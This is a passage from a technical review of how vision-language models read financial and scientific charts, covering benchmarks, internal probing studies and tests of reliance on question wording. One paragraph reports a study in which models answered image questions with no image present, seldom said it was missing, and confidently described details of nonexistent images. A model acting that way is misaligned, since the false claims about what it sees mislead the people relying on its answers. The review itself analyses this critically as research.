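There is little direct evidence on how well models read these charts. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on CFMME* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 790 questions drawn from Chinese financial practice, covering candlesticks, tables, shareholding diagrams and ordinary charts. The best model, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, got 54.9% of these questions right, and GPT-4o got 37.1%. Chen and colleagues don't give a separate score for candlesticks, so it's unclear whether they were harder than the rest.

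*FinMTM* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 11,133 Chinese and English questions, also mixes candlestick charts with other images. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 92.1% of the single-choice questions correctly and scored 78.4% on questions with several correct options, where one wrong selection means zero for that question. A rough reading is often enough to choose between four options, so these scores probably overstate how precisely the model reads.

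In the low-scoring calculations from FinMTM's multi-turn conversations, models usually reasoned coherently but started from the wrong numbers. They confused two curves or two panels, or mistook a local peak for the highest point on the whole chart. Some mixed up percentages and basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which puts an answer off by a factor of 100.

Other candlestick tests ask models to recognize patterns or predict prices, but their scores are hard to interpret as evidence of reading. A model could read every candle perfectly and still fail to predict the next one, and Hu, Xiao and Xu (2026) point out in *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?* that it remains unclear whether seeing the chart improves forecasts at all. A model could also name a pattern correctly without reading the individual candles, because many patterns occur at the end of a rise or fall and could be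 guessed from the trend alone. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) therefore gives a model credit only if it beats both chance and a simple rule based on the trend. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026) covers 138 types of candlestick tasks with checkable answers and lets models run code, on the grounds that looking at the chart often isn't reliable enough.

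### Charts from company presentations

FinChart-Bench tests models on 1,200 charts from company presentations, 120 for each year from 2015 to 2024. GPT-4.1 wrote six questions per chart: two true-or-false, two multiple-choice and two with numerical answers. Shu and colleagues checked all 7,200 questions by hand, corrected wrong answers and removed unclear questions, which left 7,016.

The numerical questions often require a calculation, but each answer is a single number that must match the answer key exactly. Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the answer doesn't need a unit because the question states it.

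The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 26 models.

| Model | True or false | Multiple choice | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 89.7 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 83.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 77.6 | 57.6 |
| Mistral 3.1 (24B) | 93.0 | 84.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.1 | 82.8 | 37.3 |

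Some of the drop comes from the question format. Guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions right and a quarter of the multiple-choice ones, but almost none of the numerical ones. A model can also use a rough reading of the chart to rule out false statements and wrong options.

Shu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Mistral 3.1 all did poorly on numerical questions about plain bar, line and area charts, and better when the chart printed its values. They conclude that the models have trouble lining up a mark with its axis. That fits the evidence from other benchmarks, but scoring by exact match exaggerates the effect, because the answer key for an unlabelled bar is also someone's reading of the chart.

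The same problem may explain why all eight proprietary models scored between 57% and 64% on numerical questions. Shu and colleagues suggest these models may be approaching a bottleneck. But some of the answer keys may be impossible to reproduce exactly, in which case even a model that read the charts perfectly would lose points. GPT-4.1 may also have benefited from writing the first draft of the keys. It slightly outscored GPT-5 on numerical questions despite scoring 9 points lower on multiple choice.

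Shu and colleagues checked everything by hand because they don't trust current models to judge charts or questions for a benchmark. They had used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find charts in the slides, and they discarded nearly half of the more than 130,000 images it extracted because the images were incomplete, irrelevant or of poor quality. They also argue that models aren't fit to check answers when they can't align marks with axes and often fail to follow instructions. The strongest models tend to fail on the same types of charts, so having several of them vote might not help much.

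This evidence is indirect, since finding charts on a slide is a different task from judging answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small model. In FinMTM, Zhang and colleagues compared model judges with people directly, using 120 conversations that financial annotators had also scored. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.78 with the human scores, or 0.81 when it could see the image. With the image, the correlation was 0.86 for objective questions but only 0.54 for subjective ones. A model judge therefore seems reasonable for comparing an answer with a good key, but these results don't show that it could write or correct the key.

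### Charts compared with text and tables

*When Tables Go Crazy* (Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do badly on financial charts simply because financial documents are difficult. It used SCRIBE FINANCE, a benchmark of 1,204 questions about French investment documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 drafted the questions, and a financial expert rewrote or removed 75% of them. The table shows the percentage of questions that six open models answered correctly.

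| Model | Text | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.8 | 85.8 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.0 | 85.0 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.0 | 85.8 | 46.1 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 87.8 | 71.7 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.4 | 80.0 | 45.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 88.4 | 51.7 | 34.4 |

Unlike text and tables, charts require models to get information from positions and shapes. Having to process an image can't alone explain the low chart scores, because the table questions used images too. French isn't the problem either, since every model got about 88% or more on text.

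The size of the gap is less certain. There are only 128 chart questions, so each chart score could easily be off by 8 points. Not all of the questions ask for values, either. One asks for a count of consecutive periods that meet a certain condition. The models also had to answer briefly and without explanation, which probably lowers scores most on questions that need several steps.

Mouilleron and colleagues tested models on a separate set of 65 questions about text and tables, asked in conversations where later questions build on earlier ones. Models got between 63% and 86% right when given the correct earlier answers, and between 46% and 59% when they had to rely on their own. Errors in earlier steps can also carry over into the answer to the profit question.

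### Exact answers and estimates

*FinDocMRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates questions that have an exact numerical answer from those that require estimating a value from a figure. The benchmark has 12,207 questions about 2,878 financial reports, including 2,405 exact and 2,454 estimation questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and answers from the charts alone. Three financial researchers then reviewed each question and kept it only if none of them found a flaw, which left about 55%. The models being tested had to answer from the whole report.

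The stronger models did much worse on estimates than on exact answers, even though estimates could be off by up to 5% and exact answers had to match the answer key.

| | Exact answers | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 85.0% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | 20.7% |

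Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores of two professional analysts. That average was 22 points lower on estimates than on exact answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was 25 points lower, so estimating was harder for both the analysts and the model. Gemini still seems to have some extra trouble with it, because its score was about three quarters of the analysts' on exact answers but only 60% of theirs on estimates.

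Inaccurate answer keys may be part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the keys for the estimates, yet it matched them only 20.7% of the time when it took the test. The test was harder than writing the keys, because the model had to find the right charts in a full report. But reviewers who check whether an estimate looks right don't necessarily measure it precisely, so some keys could be off by more than the allowed 5%. That would also help explain why the experts failed on more than a third of the estimates.

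Models have difficulty finding the relevant chart in a full report. They generally did better when they received cropped charts at the original resolution, and Doubao-1.6 Vision, a ByteDance model, gained more than 9 points on exact answers. Drawing red boxes around the relevant charts in the full report often made strong models worse, perhaps because the boxes covered some of the content. The number of charts a question involved mattered less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 61.3% on questions about one chart and 57.2% on questions about three or more.

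A published question similar to the profit question above asks for the product of two values from different pages. One is the operating capacity, shown as one segment of a stacked bar, and the other is a base-case cost, marked by a diamond. The correct calculation is 38 × 0.7 = 26.6. Qwen3-VL-30B found the right charts but used the height of the whole stacked bar (95) and the top of the cost bar (0.8), so it answered 76. It read both values accurately and multiplied them correctly, but it chose the wrong marks, a mistake GPT-5 did not make.

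### Reading or financial knowledge?

Some of these questions require financial knowledge. To answer the profit question, a reader has to know that profit is revenue times margin, and that operating and net margins give different profits. Financial knowledge can also help catch a misreading, since a 30% margin would look suspicious for a supermarket chain but not for a software company.

Still, leading models seem to have more trouble with the numbers than with the finance. In FinDocMRE, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 87.3% of the objective questions that required logical deduction, but 51.2% of those that required calculation. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 scored 4.41 out of 5 and the human experts scored 4.25. A panel of three models gave those scores and might favour the way other models write, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5.4 analyses reports better than an analyst. FinMTM's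 judge scored each of eight Qwen models 13 to 16 points lower on data accuracy than on financial logic.

CFMME provides the cleanest comparison. Chen and colleagues asked the same questions about financial tables twice, once with an image of the table and once with its contents as HTML text. Both versions required the same financial knowledge, so any improvement with HTML had to come from not having to read the image.

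| Model | Image of the table | Table as text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 68.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard | 61.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 65.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 59.1% | 66.7% |

Giving each model the text of the tables eliminated between a fifth and just over a third of its errors. The remaining errors must come from gaps in financial knowledge, mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic, or faulty answer keys. But tables print every value, so the test leaves out the hardest part of reading a chart, which is estimating values that aren't printed. Reading probably accounts for a larger share of errors on charts that require this. Measuring that share would require repeating the experiment with charts and comparing answers from the image with answers from the underlying data.

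## Where inside the model does the value get lost?

When a model reads a bar of 37 as 35, the vision encoder may have failed to record exactly where the bar ends. This is an encoding failure, and later parts of the model can then only guess the exact value. In an extraction failure, the encoder records the position, but the language model fails to recover it from the encoder's output. If the question requires a calculation, such as the difference between two bars, the model may also read both bars correctly but subtract wrongly, which is an arithmetic failure.

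Each failure needs a different remedy. A better encoder does little for a language model that fails to use what the encoder provides, and a calculator helps only with arithmetic. But a wrong answer doesn't reveal which failure caused it, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model. Outside researchers can do this only with open models, and most of the ones they have examined are small.

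In these models, the encoder usually holds more information than the language model uses. The evidence for this is strong for rough positions but much weaker for reading precise values between ticks, which many charts require.

### Two ways to look inside a model

The encoder and the language model both work in a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's lists of numbers into new ones. A linear probe tests whether the numbers at one layer contain a particular piece of information, such as the height of a bar. Building one takes three steps:

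1. Run the model on many charts whose values are known, and save the numbers from the chosen layer.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the value from the saved numbers.
3. Test the classifier on charts it hasn't seen.

The classifier calculates a score for each possible answer and picks the highest:

score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + b

Here h1, h2 and so on are the saved numbers, and the classifier learns a separate set of weights (w1, w2, …) and a constant b for each answer. It can only multiply and add, so it can do little computation of its own. If it succeeds, the information is present in an easily accessible form. If it fails, the information may be missing or stored in a more complicated form.

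Comparing the probe's output with the true value and the model's answer shows whether an error arose on the vision side or the language side. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for counts of stones on a grid. It attributes any gap between the true count and the probe's count to the vision side, and any gap between the probe's count and the model's answer to the language side. If a chart's bar is at 37 and the probe gives 37 but the model answers 35, this method would attribute the whole error to the language side.

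A probe that sees enough of the model's internal numbers may learn the task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the model. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) check for this by training a second probe on shuffled labels; that probe should do badly. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe may rely on numbers that the rest of the model ignores.

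Activation patching tests what the model uses. It needs two charts that differ in one respect, such as a bar that stands at 37 in one and 42 in the other:

1. Run the model on the chart with the 37 bar and save its internal numbers.
2. Run it on the chart with the 42 bar, but at one layer replace the numbers for certain patches with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish its answer.

If the model now answers 37 when the bar shows 42, the substituted numbers carry the information behind its answer. Repeating this with other patches and layers shows where that information is.

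### Scatter plots on a grid

Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford used both methods on FUGU (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding), a set of 3,968 questions about 768 generated scatter plots. Each plot has 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points. No two points on a plot share both shape and colour, so "the red triangle" can refer to only one point. Both axes run from 0 to 8 with a labelled tick at every whole number, and every point has whole-number coordinates. The questions ask for the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the point furthest in some direction, or the average position of all the points.

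Three open models, LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, got 55%, 55.7% and 69.3% of the questions right. All three counted perfectly when there was one point and always failed when there were 16.

Models often wrote out coordinates before answering, so Tartaglini and colleagues asked them to list the coordinates of every point. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy peaked at 60% on plots with two points and also fell to 20%. InternVL3 stayed close to perfect throughout.

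The researchers then gave the models the true coordinates, which substantially improved LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision on most tasks. When the models started from their own coordinates instead, their results improved little or got worse. InternVL3 changed little either way, probably because its own coordinates were already accurate. Many of the wrong answers therefore came from misread positions rather than bad arithmetic.

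LLaMA-3.2's answers about distance were an exception, because giving it the true coordinates did not improve them. It used the right formula and was usually within one unit of the right answer, so many of these errors probably came from squaring and taking square roots.

To find out where the positions got lost, Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes on 1,200 images and tested them on 400 whose points had coordinate combinations absent from the training images. Probes on the vision encoder recovered the position of every point with 100% accuracy in all three models. Inside the language model, accuracy rose gradually in LLaMA-3.2 but never reached the encoder's level, dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the handoff from the encoder to the language model.

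The probe results are harder to interpret for the language model than for the encoder because the language model probes used the representations of the question's words. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the image tokens pass through the language model alongside those words, so a low score could mean that the position was still represented in the image tokens rather than lost.

Patching also showed that in the encoder's early layers, the information about a point was in the patches that contained it. In later layers it spread to other patches, so replacing only the point's own patches changed the answer less often. The information stayed more concentrated in InternVL3, which may have made it easier for the language model to extract, though this explanation is tentative because only three models were tested.

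### What coordinates and training could not fix

When questions were about the overall pattern of many points, supplying the true coordinates stopped helping and consistently lowered accuracy. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this on plots of 16 to 128 points, asking whether a correlation was above 0.5, which cluster a point belonged to, what kind of curve fitted the data, and which point was an outlier. Methods that convert a chart to a table before answering may have the same problem, since a list of 128 pairs of numbers can be a poor substitute for the picture.

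They also fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 examples of all nine tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Model | Position, before | Position, after | All nine tasks, before | All nine tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 | 63.9 | 91.7 | 54.2 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 41.9 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 77.9 |
| InternVL3 | 91.5 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 85.9 |

After training, the models got 98–99% of their training examples right but only 78–86% of the test questions. Tartaglini and colleagues take this gap as a sign of fundamental constraints in how current VLMs are built. The position scores don't support that conclusion well, because training fixed most of the errors in reading single points. Much of the remaining shortfall was in other tasks. LLaMA-3.2 still got only half of the questions about average position right, and LLaVA-OneVision about a third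 of those about distance.

The position scores also show that comparing a probe with an untrained model is somewhat unfair, because the probe learns from 1,200 labelled plots and the model gets none. After training, the models scored only 1 to 12 points below the encoder probes' 100%. In a May 2026 conference abstract, Tartaglini and colleagues repeated their conclusion about the handoff but not the one about architecture.

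### Reading between the ticks

Because every point in FUGU lies on the grid, a probe only has to choose among eight positions on each axis. LLaMA-3.2 divides a 560-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, so neighbouring positions are several patches apart. The encoder could pass this test just by recording which patches contain the red triangle. But in the earlier bar example, each unit takes up 6 pixels, so the tops of bars at 37 and 38 can fall within the same patch.

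FUGU also never requires interpolation. Every position lines up with labelled ticks, so a model that always rounded to the nearest tick could answer every position question correctly. In the PlotGround benchmark of biology figures, Zhang and colleagues found that models often answered with a labelled tick value even when the mark clearly lay elsewhere. In one example, a bar with a value of 4.99 visibly extended past the last label, 4. Models tended to read values correctly near ticks but not between them.

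*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on fine detail. In this test, models copy a grid of coloured squares as a table of numbers. Every image is 512 pixels wide and both encoders tested use 16-pixel patches, so each square fills exactly one patch on a 32 × 32 grid, and four squares share a patch on a 64 × 64 grid. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small probe, somewhat more powerful than a linear one, to recover the colours from the encoder. The table shows the percentage of squares the probe got right with three colours, where guessing would get about 33%.

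| Grid | Squares per patch | InternVL3.5-8B encoder | Qwen3-VL-8B encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 48 × 48 | 2.25 | 98.8 | 72.3 |
| 64 × 64 | 4 | 69.3 | 54.8 |

The full models failed much sooner. Neither could copy a single 9 × 9 grid without a mistake, and at 12 × 12 Qwen3-VL got 35% of the squares right, barely better than guessing. These models therefore had an extraction problem, because the encoder kept far more than the model could report, and an encoding problem, because the encoder also lost detail smaller than a patch.

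Both problems may be less severe when reading a single bar. The full model had to write 144 numbers in order for a 12 × 12 grid, and its accuracy fell as it moved right and down, so it was partly losing track of its position in the grid. The encoding task was also harder than recording where a bar ends. Four squares in three colours can appear in 81 combinations, whereas a single bar can end at only about 16 pixel heights within a patch. Niu and colleagues got exact readings from InternVL3.5 on clean bar charts, which shows that such detail can survive. A financial chart with several lines crossing in one patch is probably closer to the coloured grid.

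### What happens when a reading succeeds

Niu and colleagues used activation patching to study how Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B read bars. They made pairs of charts in which one bar differed by one tick, then inserted numbers from the original chart while the model processed the changed one. They measured the effect as

restoration = (M_patched − M_changed) / (M_original − M_changed)

M measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the changed one, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to each. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

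Patching only the area around the top of the bar gave a score of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the part of the bar that was the same in both charts gave 0.33 and 0.49, although that part covered about twice as many tokens. So the models got the height mainly from the area around the top of the bar.

Niu and colleagues then tested whether a model could combine a height from one chart with a scale from another. Suppose a chart shows a bar at 20 on an axis with ticks every 5. A second chart raises the bar by one tick, to 25. A third keeps the bar's original height but doubles the scale, so its value is 40. If the model takes the height from the second chart and the scale from the third, it should answer 50, which none of the three charts shows. InternVL favoured the combined value over the three charts' own values in 99.6% of cases, and Qwen did so in 90.8%. When both pieces came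 from a single chart showing the combined value, Qwen favoured it in 99.6% of cases. Both models therefore compute something like the interpolation formula, which takes position and scale as separate inputs.

Legends seem to work differently. When two legend entries were swapped, the information needed to undo the swap was at first in the legend's own tokens. In the middle layers, the words naming the series in the question also carried it. Resetting those words reduced the effect of restoring the legend from 0.97 to 0.54 in Qwen and from 0.91 to 0.70 in InternVL. A model can therefore measure a bar well and still lose track of which bar the question is about.

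Niu and colleagues inserted the numbers at the point where the image enters the language model. Their results show that a bar's height can reach the language model in a form it uses. But they did this only with charts that both models had read correctly, and they moved each bar by a whole tick, so the experiments don't show where the error occurs when a model misreads a chart.

The models' ordinary answers suggest that reading the axis scale is a weak point. When the two charts in a pair differed only in axis scale, Qwen got both values right in 72% of cases and InternVL in 85%. When the charts differed in bar height, both models did so about 95% of the time. A model could have the right position and still fail to convert it into a number, as with the logarithmic axes in PlotGround, and a probe for position wouldn't detect that failure.

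### The case for better encoders

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* that the encoder remains a critical bottleneck. They studied a version of CLIP, an OpenAI image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. This version takes images 336 pixels wide and was used in many early open VLMs.

They first tested whether CLIP could pick the right caption for a chart from several similar ones. For example, the correct caption gives the share of anaemic children in Malawi in 1991 as 76.3%, and a false one gives 40.6%. CLIP chose correctly 25.5% of the time on average, against 21.3% for random guessing. Training it on about 8 million captions, mostly of charts and including false ones with plausible values, raised its score to 51.4%.

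Next, they built VLMs on the original and improved encoders and trained some of these VLMs on 250,000 chart examples. The table shows results for their 13-billion-parameter model, whose encoder was kept fixed while the rest was trained. The average covers ten scores from seven benchmarks.

| Encoder | Chart training for the VLM | PlotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | No | 12.6% | 25.9% |
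| Original CLIP | Yes | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Improved CLIP | Yes | 44.8% | 56.0% |

Chart training doubled the average score without changing the encoder, so the original CLIP must have recorded much more than the caption test showed. As a check, Liu and colleagues replaced the encoder's learned weights with random numbers, and the model couldn't learn the chart tasks at all. They suggest that a language model can learn to extract information in forms too complicated for caption matching to reveal.

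The improved encoder added another 3 points, or about 5 in a smaller, 3.8-billion-parameter model. Its advantage on PlotQA shrank from more than 4 points to about 1 when the VLM was trained on more examples, up to 800,000. But it kept a 4-point lead on the hard version of DVQA, a set of questions about bar charts. The improved encoder therefore made the information easier to extract and probably also supplied some that the original had lost.

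These results are compatible with FUGU's. The original CLIP could record a point's position on an eight-step grid, as the FUGU encoders did, and still lose the detail needed to read a value to within 5% on a small, crowded chart. Training also affects which part limits a model's accuracy. When Meta added vision to LLaMA-3.2, it trained the encoder and the layers connecting it to the language model, but not the language model itself. That may help explain why extraction was weak. Liu and colleagues trained their language models heavily on charts, which improved extraction, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from the encoder.

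Even so, extraction seems to be the larger problem in a model without chart training. In their experiment, better extraction added 27 points on average, and a better encoder added about 3. Their best 13-billion-parameter model in this comparison still got more than half of the PlotQA questions wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those errors came from extraction and how many from the encoder.

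### Models that overlook what they encode

The same pattern appears in tasks other than chart reading. In *Why Vision Language Models Struggle with Visual Arithmetic?*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that vision encoders typically captured enough information to count objects and compare lengths, but the language model often failed to decode it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with direct readouts of their encoders on tasks such as judging which of two points is further away. The readouts did much better than the full models, which scored close to chance. The visual information remained accessible throughout the model, and fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the adapter.

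Chandhok and colleagues measured accuracy at each stage of LLaVA-1.5. On images with one to four objects, probes recovered the count from the encoder 93% of the time and from the adapter 94%, while the model answered correctly 81% of the time. On dog breeds, accuracy was 92% at the encoder, 89% at the adapter and 20% in the model's answers. For these tasks, almost all of the loss came after the adapter.

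For spatial relations, though, probes on the encoders were right only about half the time about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. Chandhok and colleagues see this as a weakness of the encoders, but their method may be partly responsible. They averaged the numbers from all the patches before training the probe, which can remove information about where things are. Tartaglini and colleagues kept every patch separate. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) also used averaged numbers and found that probes could estimate quantities roughly but rarely exactly. On one task, the probes got the full answer right at most 4.4% of the time.

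Newer work mostly supports the view that extraction is a problem. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a 10,800-image counting test, finds that information about number appears early in the encoder and that differences between models arise mainly in the language model. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) finds that models locate the relevant evidence but don't make full use of it. Highlighting the image regions that the models' own deeper layers had picked out raised the accuracy of models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without training.

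If extraction were the only problem, a larger language model on the same encoder should read better. That happened in Grid2Matrix, where Qwen3-VL-32B got 62% of the squares right on 12 × 12 grids, against 35% for the 8B version. But *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), which tests models on gauges, rulers and other instruments, found no consistent gain from larger language models in the Qwen family. Reading an axis is more like reading a gauge than copying colours, because it also requires locating a mark between ticks.

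A better encoder isn't always enough either. Zhang and colleagues found that the much larger encoder in InternVL3.5-38B kept slightly more detail than the one in the 14B version, yet the full 38B model scored 40% on 12 × 12 grids, compared with 46% for the 14B model. The language model can also compensate for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened the visual information in three VLMs and found that the language model could largely make up for it. A good answer therefore doesn't prove that the encoder preserved the visual detail well.

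### Larger and newer models

Leading proprietary models no longer have trouble with the simplest task, reading positions. GPT-5 got every position question in FUGU right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6%, compared with 86.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 answered only 19.7% of the questions about average positions correctly, but misread coordinates are unlikely to be the reason.

These models still make mistakes when an image is crowded. In Grid2Matrix, Gemini 3 Flash copied 97% of 9 × 9 grids and 70% of 12 × 12 grids perfectly. It copied no 20 × 20 grid perfectly, although it got 88% of the squares right. GPT-5.2 misread many values on the epidemic curves in EpiCurveBench, even though its predecessor had read FUGU's points perfectly. Outside researchers can't probe these models' encoders, so it is unclear whether such errors begin in the encoder or in the language model.

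## Do models answer from the words instead of the picture?

When a model has to supply its own answer to a question about a chart, the evidence suggests that it usually uses the chart but often misreads it. In the most direct test so far, proprietary models first answered a question correctly, and then the data in the chart changed. The models rarely repeated their old answer, and more often gave a different wrong one.

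It is still plausible that text dominates a VLM's output. If a model is asked in which year an airline's passenger numbers fell most, it can answer 2020 without using the chart. A model's textual prior is what it can guess in this way from the wording of a question and general knowledge. Training may encourage such guessing because it rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reaches it.

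But a model that could have guessed 2020 may still have read it off the chart. Researchers try to tell which it did by removing the image, changing the question but keeping the image, or changing the chart but keeping the question.

### Removing the image

The no-image test repeats a benchmark's questions without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks of medical images, exam questions and videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, and they seldom mentioned that anything was missing. In a separate test with 200 questions about images that didn't exist, leading models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

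Most of the six benchmarks are multiple choice, so chance accounts for part of these scores. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 got 76% right with the images and 48% without. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy without the images, but random guessing would have scored 25%, which is about a third of its accuracy with them.

The wording of the prompt also matters. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that acts as if it had an image picks up on hidden patterns in the questions. To show how strong such patterns can be, they trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat the leading VLMs and radiologists on new questions from that benchmark. They don't claim that models never use images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), another multiple-choice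 test, models scored 49–60% without the images and 57–94% with them, so some gained far more from the images than others.

Models have less room to guess when a question asks for a number. *See or Recall* (2025) found that a model could answer only about 14% of 1,250 ChartQA questions without the charts, and that multiple-choice chart tests were easier than ChartQA to answer this way. In *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026), seven VLMs lost 10 to 26 points on multiple-choice questions when the chart was missing, but still got 78–92% right on questions about an element's role in a chart. On another type of question, InternVL3-8B did better without the chart (67.7%) than with it (56.3%).

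### Changing the question

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks. Of these, 120 belong to a category of charts and graphics, which also includes diagrams and tables. Each image came with an original question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four more:

- **Rewritten:** a harder version of the original question.
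- **Sub-questions:** a single question that combines several smaller ones about the image.
- **Chat:** a similar combination, but with the smaller questions developed one by one in a conversation and the original question added.
- **Image only:** a question written from the image, with no text to build on.

Eleven models answered all five sets of questions with the images present. The table shows the percentage they got right, according to a model judge.

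| Model | Original | Image only | Rewritten | Sub-questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 42.0 | 45.7 | 56.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 31.6 | 41.7 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 33.3 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9 | 27.3 | 37.0 | 41.8 | 43.7 |
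| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 15.9 | 20.6 | 28.9 | 36.1 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 10.0 | 19.1 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 13.2 | 18.7 | 29.8 | 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 12.6 | 16.5 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 15.2 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 37.6 |

Every model scored lowest on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, although it had written those questions itself. Five small open models fell furthest, to between 10% and 16%. Singla and colleagues report this as a pattern among open models, but Qwen3.5-9B is also small and open, and it scored highest of all on these questions.

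The scores for charts and graphics are only partly usable. On the image-only questions in this category, four of those five small models got between 2.5% and 7.5% right, and Llama-3.2 got 17.5%. For the other six models, the published category scores don't average to the overall scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's category scores average about 48%, but its overall score is 31.6%.

Singla and colleagues then withheld the images from six of the open models, which answered only 1% to 9% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and question set. They didn't run this test on the proprietary models, partly because of the cost.

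The low scores without images are good evidence that the questions require the image. They don't show that models ignore an image when they have one, and they are evidence against the idea that guessing explains the falling scores in the table. If models had been guessing the original questions from the text, they should have kept much of their accuracy without the images, but they got only 5–9% of those questions right. Qwen3.5-9B scored 27 points lower on the image-only questions than on the originals. Without images, it scored 8.7% on the originals and 3.9% on the image-only questions, so guessing from the text can explain at most about 5 of the 27 points. For the other five models, it can explain 2 to 5 points of drops that range from 25 to 40.

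A question's wording can still help a model that uses the image, by identifying which part is relevant. For example, "How much did product B sell in 2021?" refers to one bar. The instructions for the image-only questions barred Gemini from describing or hinting at anything visible, which probably made it harder to tell which part of the image a question was about.

The new questions were also harder. The instructions called for extremely challenging questions, and Claude rated the image-only ones at 4.07 out of 5 for difficulty, against about 2.5 for the originals. Human reviewers corrected 43% of Gemini's own answers to the image-only questions, compared with 12–22% for the other three sets. The judge also had no fixed margin of error for numerical answers, so it may have rejected nearly correct readings of values not printed on the chart.

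To check that the questions were answerable, Singla and colleagues gave the models worked examples. The most helpful kind raised average accuracy by 8 points on the rewritten questions and by about 18 on the sub-question and chat sets. But these examples were about the same image and included the correct answers, so they gave the models in words some of what they would otherwise have had to read from the image. The gains suggest that models can reason from visual facts they fail to extract themselves. Similarly, some models did better on scatter plots when they received the true coordinates.

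### Can training reduce the reliance on text?

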